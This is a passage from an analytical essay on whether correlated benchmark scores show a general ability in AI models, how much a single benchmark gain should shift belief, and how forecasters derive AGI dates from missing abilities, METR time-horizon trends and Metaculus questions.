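1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks test different things.
2. The best explanation is a general ability that all the benchmarks draw on.
3. A gain on one benchmark is therefore evidence of a gain in general ability.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, giving more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks, and a model's place on the scale predicts its individual scores well.

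In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores and proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explained it. Researchers often measure such a pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, this sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The share is usually higher for AI models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured it on a public leaderboard, counting each model at each reasoning setting separately. Similar figures appear in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

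| Source | Data | Variation explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
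| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90.0% |

These percentages sound like a discovery about the inside of the models, but they mostly restate the correlations. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79. If every pair were correlated at that level, a single component would explain about 81% of the variance, close to the measured 79.4%. The high share is therefore further support for the first premise, but not evidence for the second.

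These studies also have not found anything like the ten separate abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Zhu's survey of earlier work includes studies that found one, three and eight factors. The number depends on the models, the benchmarks and the rule for deciding when a factor is too weak to keep.

### Why scores might correlate

Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Release dates can create a similar correlation between AI benchmarks. A model from 2019 does badly on almost every benchmark and one from 2025 does well, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will seem related if both models are included.

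Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty around that fall is wide enough to include no change. Most of the correlation seems to remain after these adjustments. But as Zhu points out, the trend over time includes real progress, so subtracting it removes some of what one wanted to measure.

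Model size is another common cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a proxy for model size. Greater size might still produce a general ability, but larger models have also typically been trained on more text about everything.

Even among models of the same age and size, the agreement would have at least three possible explanations. The models may share a general ability. They may have learned from much the same internet text, which covers the subjects of most benchmarks. Or their developers may all work on the same tests, because customers want a model that does everything and developers want many results to report at launch.

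Epoch calls a world "deep" if it has one underlying ability and "contingent" if developers must work on each ability separately. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. Its evidence for the contingent world is a weak second component in the data, which separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are good at vision and mathematics. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because older Claude models from Anthropic are at one end, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The video benchmark Video-MME has one of the largest weights on the opposite side from the agent tasks, so video understanding is apparently another ability that a focus on coding does not automatically improve.

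In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that, across more than 4,000 open models, a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. They also found that when scaling improves performance on one benchmark, performance on another can get worse.

Krakauer's data are weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains only four models, though, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

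More correlations of the same kind won't settle whether a gain on one ability is evidence of general progress, because they belong to what Pearl calls the level of association and the question is about what happens when somebody intervenes. The table gives idealised predictions.

| Intervention | If models share an ability | If they share training data | If developers target the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
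| Give the models an unusual private test | Scores follow the usual ranking | Scores follow it only if the data cover the subject | Scores bear little relation to it |
| Train one model further on one task | Unrelated tasks improve too | Unrelated tasks barely change | Unrelated tasks barely change |
| Remove a subject from the training data | Scores on it fall a little | Scores on it fall a lot | Scores on it hold up if practice continues |
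| Stop practising for one benchmark | Its scores keep rising | Its scores keep rising | Its scores stall |

Epoch proposes the private test but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks also get the most attention when top models do badly on them, which biases the sample.

Training on one task is easier to arrange, at least with small models. The closest example in the earlier sections is Vashishtha and colleagues' experiment, in which models trained by reinforcement learning on counterfactual questions in code also got better at word problems. This shows some transfer between related tasks, but nobody tested whether the models also improved at tasks such as following a film.

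The shared factor also reflects only the abilities its benchmarks test. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and science, and none involves video or memory across sessions. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which shows that one ability can stay at zero while the general factor rises.

### Supplying a missing piece

There is also a case for optimism that doesn't assume a shared factor, on the grounds that general intelligence requires a certain set of abilities and current systems lack only a few of them. Adding one of the missing abilities should therefore bring a system much closer to general intelligence, and may make its other abilities more useful. For example, an assistant that writes excellent code but forgets every project overnight would benefit greatly from being able to remember last week's work. Under the stricter averaging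 rules for AGI scores, even a small improvement from zero raises the total sharply.

The premise that only a few abilities are missing is weak. Researchers identify missing abilities by looking at what current systems fail to do, and later failures appear only once systems get past earlier ones. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, explained in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that AI systems made little progress on the first ARC test for about five years, until reasoning models began to improve on it in 2024. A list of missing abilities drawn up in 2019 from that test alone would have left out most of what the later ARC-AGI-3 measures.

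Under Kamradt's working definition, AGI exists when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. By that standard, giving AI a missing ability is progress, but we can't tell what fraction of the progress needed for AGI it represents, because nobody knows how many abilities are missing.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had been making this kind of error since the field began. He called it the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that early programs and true AI lie on one continuum, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

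Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists the same error first among four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3, each hailed as a first step towards something much more general. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

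According to the objection, a gain on a task counts as progress towards AGI only if the task lies on the path to AGI, and nobody has shown that it does, so the gain alone is no evidence. The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon illustrates this, but it works because we know why climbing fails. Trees end, and rockets work on a different principle. Nobody knows whether language models have a similar limit, or where it would be.

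The best reply is that the examples differ. Deep Blue could only play chess, and improving it made no other program better. A language model is a single system whose scores on dozens of tasks have risen together, which is at least weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence, whatever the cause. Treating a first step as proof that the goal will be reached is a fallacy, but a first step can still be evidence that reaching it is more likely.

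Mitchell's warning about names is harder to answer. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands. Mitchell applies this criticism to benchmarks. By 2021 the best machines had beaten the human scores on tests with "question answering", "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their names, and headlines announced that computers read better than people. The tests covered very limited versions of those abilities, and machines could use shortcuts to answer many of them. The labels "episodic memory benchmark" and "counterfactual" can lead to the same mistake. A model that answers CLadder's questions by comparing two given probabilities has improved at something, but that improvement is not a first step towards counterfactual reasoning, despite the label.

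### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Suppose two programs both win 90% of the time at a new card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, would call the one that needed less practice more intelligent, provided that both started with the same built-in knowledge.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. With unlimited experience, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still generalise poorly. A high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because the developer may have achieved it by training the system on large amounts of data.

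This objection also applies to the shared factor, which might reflect skill. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests in 2024 and found a strong general factor, but concluded that it was better described as general achievement than as intelligence. It resembled crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge, and they found little sign of fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems.

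Critics of Chollet reply that a test of learning still uses particular tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Kamradt, of the ARC Prize Foundation, similarly told Scientific American that the first ARC test shows that a system can generalise within a narrow domain, and that the foundation does not claim it measures AGI.

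Efficiency is also hard to calculate in practice, because it depends on how much experience a system has had, and companies rarely disclose what is in their training data.

The definition is useful even to someone who accepts only part of it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. On that view, a skill learned from a few examples is better evidence of intelligence than the same skill learned from millions.

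### What "general" benchmarks measure

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds rooms such as the Carrot Room, and then a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. A benchmark is always specific, finite and tied to a context, they argue, while general ability is open-ended, so adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability.

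"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" criticizes the use of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general vision or general language understanding. It sets aside the stronger claim that such tests measure progress toward AGI. But Microsoft called its model's success on GLUE's successor an important milestone towards general AI in 2021.

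A finite sample can support a general conclusion, as a blood test does, but only if the sample is fair. Raji and colleagues' case studies make a convincing case that GLUE and ImageNet are not fair samples. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and filtered them largely by practical matters such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. They did not use a theory of language to decide which skills to include. ImageNet took its categories from a dictionary-like database built for another purpose, and about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India.

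Hendrycks and colleagues' definition partly answers this objection, because they chose its abilities from a theory. The objection still applies to the tasks that test each ability, such as a grocery list or a maze, because somebody has to choose them.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how they dealt with construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. According to Zhu's account of that review, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

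A standard check in psychology is that tests of the same ability should agree closely (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks. Epoch's correlations suggest why it is needed. The median correlations for benchmark pairs in the same category and in different categories were 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch's page is inconsistent about which is which. If the higher figure is for pairs in the same category, a mathematics benchmark agrees with another mathematics benchmark only slightly better than with a coding one. If the higher figure is for pairs in different categories, benchmarks agree less within a category than across categories, and the categories mean very little.

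Zhu's results are a reason to keep separate benchmarks. Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to reflect paid work, but they did not form a separate factor. When Zhu predicted scores on a work benchmark from the other eleven, several factors explained 80.8% of the variation, compared with 77.1% for a single average. The single average did better under another family of statistical methods, but those methods fitted the data less well. So a gain on one of these benchmarks mostly reflects what all of them share, plus a little that the average misses.

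### The claim of no progress at all

Some sceptics make the broader claim that language models have made no progress on any of six fundamental problems: planning for tasks that contain other tasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalising beyond the training data, and reliability.

The claim fails most clearly on generalisation. The usual example given for it is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th without more training. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on games that are new to them, and practice on similar games is unlikely to explain all of Astra's success. The games also require some planning, though over minutes rather than the weeks a large project takes.

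The sceptics are close to right about continual learning, unless keeping good notes counts as learning. The evidence on learning from video is mixed. Chatbots have become better at answering questions about videos but not clearly better at spotting impossible events, and V-JEPA 2, perhaps the best example of learning from video, is not a language model.

GPT-4 can learn quickly from examples in a prompt, but its training was far less data-efficient. Four worked examples in the prompt doubled its accuracy at adding in base 9. The training that made this possible used far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and Kamradt considers human learning orders of magnitude more efficient. On reliability, GPT-5 earned no more points than GPT-4 for avoiding made-up facts, and leading models still make mistakes when they add long numbers.

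A defender could say that these are improvements in performance, while the claim was about scientific understanding of the six problems. The claim may well be true in that sense. But then no test result could count against it, and it no longer gives much reason to expect that systems will stop improving.

### How far one result should move a belief

Neither side's arguments show that a gain is worthless or that it is decisive, so it helps to ask how much a given result should change one's mind. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Let G be the hypothesis that a new model reflects general progress, and E the evidence. Then

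P(G | E) = P(E | G) P(G) / [P(E | G) P(G) + P(E | not G) P(not G)].

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before seeing any results, someone gives G a probability of 0.3. The model then beats the record on a well-known video benchmark. General progress would probably produce such a gain, so let its probability be 0.9 if G is true. But developers who simply trained on more videos of the same kind would often produce it too, so let it be 0.6 if G is false. The new probability is

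(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

Now suppose instead that the model improves on a task nobody trained it for, such as predicting when a cinema audience will laugh. This is less likely even if progress is general, say 0.7, but it is much less likely otherwise, say 0.1. From the same starting point of 0.3,

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1.5 for the benchmark gain and 7 for the transfer. If the model failed to improve on the untargeted task, the probability of general progress would fall from 0.3 to about 0.13.

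When a model sets records on many benchmarks, we can multiply the likelihood ratios for the gains only if the gains are independent. Ten independent gains with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability of G from 0.3 to about 0.96. But if the company prepared its model for all ten benchmarks, the gains have a common cause unrelated to G, and after the first two or three, the rest add little evidence. This is why it matters whether correlated scores come from a shared ability or from shared targets.

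### What makes a gain informative

A benchmark record is weak evidence because there are many ways to get one without general progress, which keeps the second likelihood high. A more informative gain rules some of those ways out. Five features do this:

- **Transfer.** The model also improves on tasks that differ from the one its developers worked on. Targeting one test would not produce this.
- **No task-specific training.** The developers did not practise the task or close copies of it. Fine-tuning on CLadder's questions sharply raised small models' scores, so a score without this information is hard to interpret.
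- **Little outside scaffolding.** The gain does not come from software built around one kind of test. Storing EpBench's events in a graph raised GPT-4o's score a great deal without changing GPT-4o at all.
- **Robustness to changed surface form.** The score holds up when someone rewords the question, renames the people or changes the symbols. Kearns cites several studies in which such apparently meaningless changes shifted scores drastically.
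- **Learning from few examples.** The model picks up the task from a handful of cases, so its developers cannot have bought the skill with data on that task.

Each feature also makes success less likely even when progress is real, which is why the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.7 in the example. A failure on one of them should therefore not count as proof that progress isn't real. Scaffolding needs particular care, because a note-taking system that helps with every kind of task may be a general improvement in the product even though the model's weights stay the same.

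Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is strong in several respects, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, or how much Astra improved on tasks without grids, levels or a winning move. Knowing both would help more in judging how strongly the score suggests general progress than seeing Astra gain another few points on the same test.

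## How forecasters turn missing abilities into dates

People who forecast AGI mostly use one of two methods. Some list the abilities that current systems lack and estimate when each will arrive. Others extend a measured trend, such as the length of task a model can finish, without asking which abilities further progress will require. The first method works only if the list is complete. The second needs no such list, but the forecaster still has to decide what level on the measure would count as AGI.

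### Sorting the gaps by size

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott applied the first method to GPT-5's score of 57% under the ten-ability definition of AGI. They sorted the areas where the model lost points by the size of the advance needed. The smallest is routine research and engineering, followed by a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is a paradigm shift comparable to the arrival of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

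| Gap | Main reason given | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Scores on spatial tests are rising fast | Routine |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Models gain 15 to 40 points on a visual IQ test when they get it in words, so the weakness is probably in seeing | Routine |
| Hearing | A start-up's voice models beat those of the large companies, which may not have made sound a priority | Routine |
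| Speed | Cost and speed improve every year | Routine |
| Working memory | Models already match people on text | Routine |
| Avoiding made-up facts | GPT-5 invents answers to over 30% of questions in one test, but Claude models do so far less often | Routine |
| Long-term memory storage | Large companies are working on it and have ideas close to current methods | Standard breakthrough |

Khoja then gave his own estimate of when a company will release a model that scores above 95%. He put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. If no model has passed 95% by the end of 2028, these figures imply a 60% chance that one will in the following two years.

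The evidence in the table is uneven. Claude makes things up less often, which shows that at least one company has already made progress on that gap. For intuitive physics, Khoja and Hiscott had no such progress to cite and relied on a general expectation that gains elsewhere would help. Their case that continual learning needs only a standard breakthrough is also thin, since it depends largely on company leaders' interest and a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that existing ideas might be enough.

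That last judgment matters most because of the 95% threshold. The definition awards whole points, so even a system with no other weakness needs at least six of the ten points for memory storage to pass. Khoja's date therefore can't be earlier than his date for substantial progress on continual learning. A huge context window doesn't count as a substitute under the definition.

### Combining the estimates

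A forecaster with a list also has to combine the separate chances. Suppose three abilities each have a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all three arrive is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or 34%. If one cause, such as larger training runs, will deliver either all of them or none, the chance is 70%.

A shared cause can also help without settling everything. Suppose there is an even chance that AI takes over much of AI research before 2030. If it does, each ability has a 95% chance of arriving, and if it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. Each ability still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is now

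0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.45³ ≈ 0.47.

Khoja and Hiscott's list has seven gaps. If the gaps were independent and all had to close, each would need about a 91% chance of closing by the end of 2028 to produce Khoja's 50%. That seems high for continual learning, which the article calls the most uncertain item. If continual learning had a 60% chance, the other six would need 97% each. The threshold allows a few lost points, so the real requirement is a little easier.

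The article does not calculate the 50% from separate estimates, so Khoja may be assuming that the gaps share causes. Correlated benchmark scores offer some support for this, though not for memory storage, where the score stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The list of abilities may also be too short. If AGI needed a fourth ability with a 70% chance, the first example's figure for independent abilities would fall from 34% to 24%.

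### Dates for continual learning

In a June post, Patel (2025) treated the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and rated their work on small writing tasks at five out of ten. He complained that he could not coach them to do better, as he could a human editor. Even a coding assistant that kept summaries would often undo an earlier improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

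Patel was no more optimistic six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expected AGI, meaning roughly AI that can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two. He also predicted that by 2030 he would see great progress on continual learning and then notice that something else was missing. This had happened before. He would once have expected a model as good as Gemini 3 to automate half of knowledge work, but it had not.

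Amodei disagrees about the difficulty and importance of the problem. In a July interview with Kantrowitz (2025), he imagined ten million Nobel laureates who could never absorb another textbook, and argued that they would still make many discoveries in biology. He added that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning overcame it. That is only one precedent, and Patel drew a different lesson from it, noting that the idea behind reasoning models looked simple in hindsight but took about two years to turn into a product.

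Patel and Amodei argued this point in an interview in February 2026. Amodei said that users of Anthropic's coding assistant rarely complained about its lack of experience at their company, because it could read the codebase into its context window. Patel replied that code is unusual because the codebase serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Most of what his video editors learn over six months probably isn't written down. Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. He put roughly even odds on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, whether or not continual learning was solved.

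Hassabis includes continual learning among the abilities AGI still needs, and in the same month he estimated that AGI was five to eight years away, as Sharma reported. According to a Tom's Guide headline two months later, he suggested that human-level AI could arrive by 2028, though this may be an early possibility more than a revised estimate. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious. His October 2025 interview with Patel is titled "AGI is still a decade away", and he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult.

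| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | Late 2025 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Continual learning | "Good chance" by early 2027 or 2028 |
| Khoja | October 2025 | AGI score above 95% | 50% by end of 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | Learning on the job like a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Hassabis | February 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2031–2034 |
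| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 |

These forecasts concern different events, so the nine-year gap between the first and last dates overstates the disagreement. Someone who thinks many abilities are missing could agree with Amodei about continual learning and with Karpathy about AGI.

### Checking the prediction for 2026

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the most easily checked prediction of the group. *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (gu-log, 2026) traces it to the podcast *No Priors*, apparently to the episode *The 2026 AI Forecast*, which hosts Guo and Gil (2025) published on 19 December 2025.

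By late November 2026, no leading company appeared to have released a model that keeps learning from everyday use by updating its weights. In May, Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, described a growing sense that continual learning was among the largest gaps between people and AI. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated it as something to come, while models passed text files of notes from one session to the next. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. But he was describing what his own methods could do, and they would still have to work in a large commercial model.

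The prediction therefore looks wrong if "solved" means making lasting changes to a model's weights without damaging its older knowledge. Someone who counts notes and long contexts as continual learning could argue that the prediction came closer to being right, because models got better at using both. It is unclear from Douglas's phrase which meaning he intended.

The small prediction market *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* is a more testable version. It requires a major conceptual advance that works in general language models, so a paper with good results is not enough. Traders gave it a 39% chance in October 2025. However, the market would still count a model that makes better use of a long context, so it could resolve "yes" without any change to the model's weights.

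### Extending the line for longer tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then records how often a model succeeds on each. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, and h is its 50% time horizon. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, and the model itself may finish much sooner or later.

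*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months. The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000.

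| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The choice of doubling time and target moves the forecast date by more than three years, while errors in the starting point matter much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction delays every date by about six weeks. A larger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the trend line now extends beyond that limit.

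Forecasts based on the trend have also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in mid-January how far the horizon would rise during the year, and by early March that prediction looked clearly too low.

Memory does not appear in the formula, but it may affect the trend. Each attempt starts afresh, so a model does not benefit from having done a similar task the day before. Within a long task, it must rely on its context window and any notes to keep track of what it has tried. The rise to 12 hours suggests that these aids are adequate for about a day and a half of human work. If they fail on work that takes weeks, the horizon's growth should slow, and a forecaster who only extends the line would miss the slowdown. If the horizon keeps doubling while the weights stay frozen, Patel's case for a major obstacle will be weaker, at least for software.

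The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend as one input to its forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the trend's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. In that scenario, developers introduce continual learning gradually. They first add a round of training every week and later every day, with more and more data from real jobs, until better methods replace these rounds in mid-2027.

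One of the scenario's authors explained the reasoning in a comment on Patel's June 2025 post. He expected a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, in early 2028, after which AI would speed up research so much that an innovation one might otherwise expect in 2032 would arrive within the year. He therefore gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. On this view, continual learning is largely a product of automated research, whereas Khoja and Hiscott treat it as a gap for researchers to close on the way to AGI.

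Patel found this order implausible because he doubted that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to the post, thought the order was likely. He argued that AI could make up for slow learning with far more practice and data, and that full automation of AI research would probably come before AI learned from experience as efficiently as the best people. By his estimate, a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many, so a system with human efficiency and that much computation would quickly become far more capable than any person.

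Some evidence suggests that research can speed up first. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made work about 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Both are Anthropic's claims about itself, and neither shows that faster research will solve continual learning.

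### Why the Metaculus date moved back

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. On 26 July 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general" system was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. The median for a stronger "general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900. In August 2025, the date for the weaker system had been April 2027, so it moved sixteen months later in less than a year, while scores on most benchmarks were rising.

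The criteria explain at least part of this. The weaker question requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest last held in 2019
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns require common sense to interpret
- do better than about three quarters of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
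- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

GPT-4 already scored above the required level in SAT mathematics in 2023, according to OpenAI. But any model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and companies have little commercial reason to remove them from the training data, stage a Loebner-style contest or publish results on a 1984 game. A model can therefore set records on newer and harder tests without bringing the question closer to resolution. The date depends partly on when somebody arranges the right demonstration and how strictly Metaculus applies the rules.

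Such a date can move back without any bad news about AI. Suppose there is the same small chance every month that a system qualifies. The median then stays the same distance ahead as long as no system has qualified. It was twenty months away in August 2025, so eleven months later, if nobody had changed their opinion of AI, it would still be twenty months away, in March 2028. Under this assumption, waiting accounts for eleven of the sixteen months by which the median moved. The other five could reflect doubts about AI or a growing belief that nobody would run the tests, and the published median isn't enough to separate the two.

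The July reading also predates GPT-6 Astra by more than five weeks. Forecasts of a different event, AI improving itself, were moving the other way in October. Zvi noted in *AI #190* that the expected dates kept getting earlier and were moving into 2027.

The stronger Metaculus question requires more, including the ability to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Its later date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, which the scored definition of AGI leaves out. Neither question requires a system to remember last week's work or improve at a job over several months, so both could resolve with the problem Patel considers most important still unsolved.
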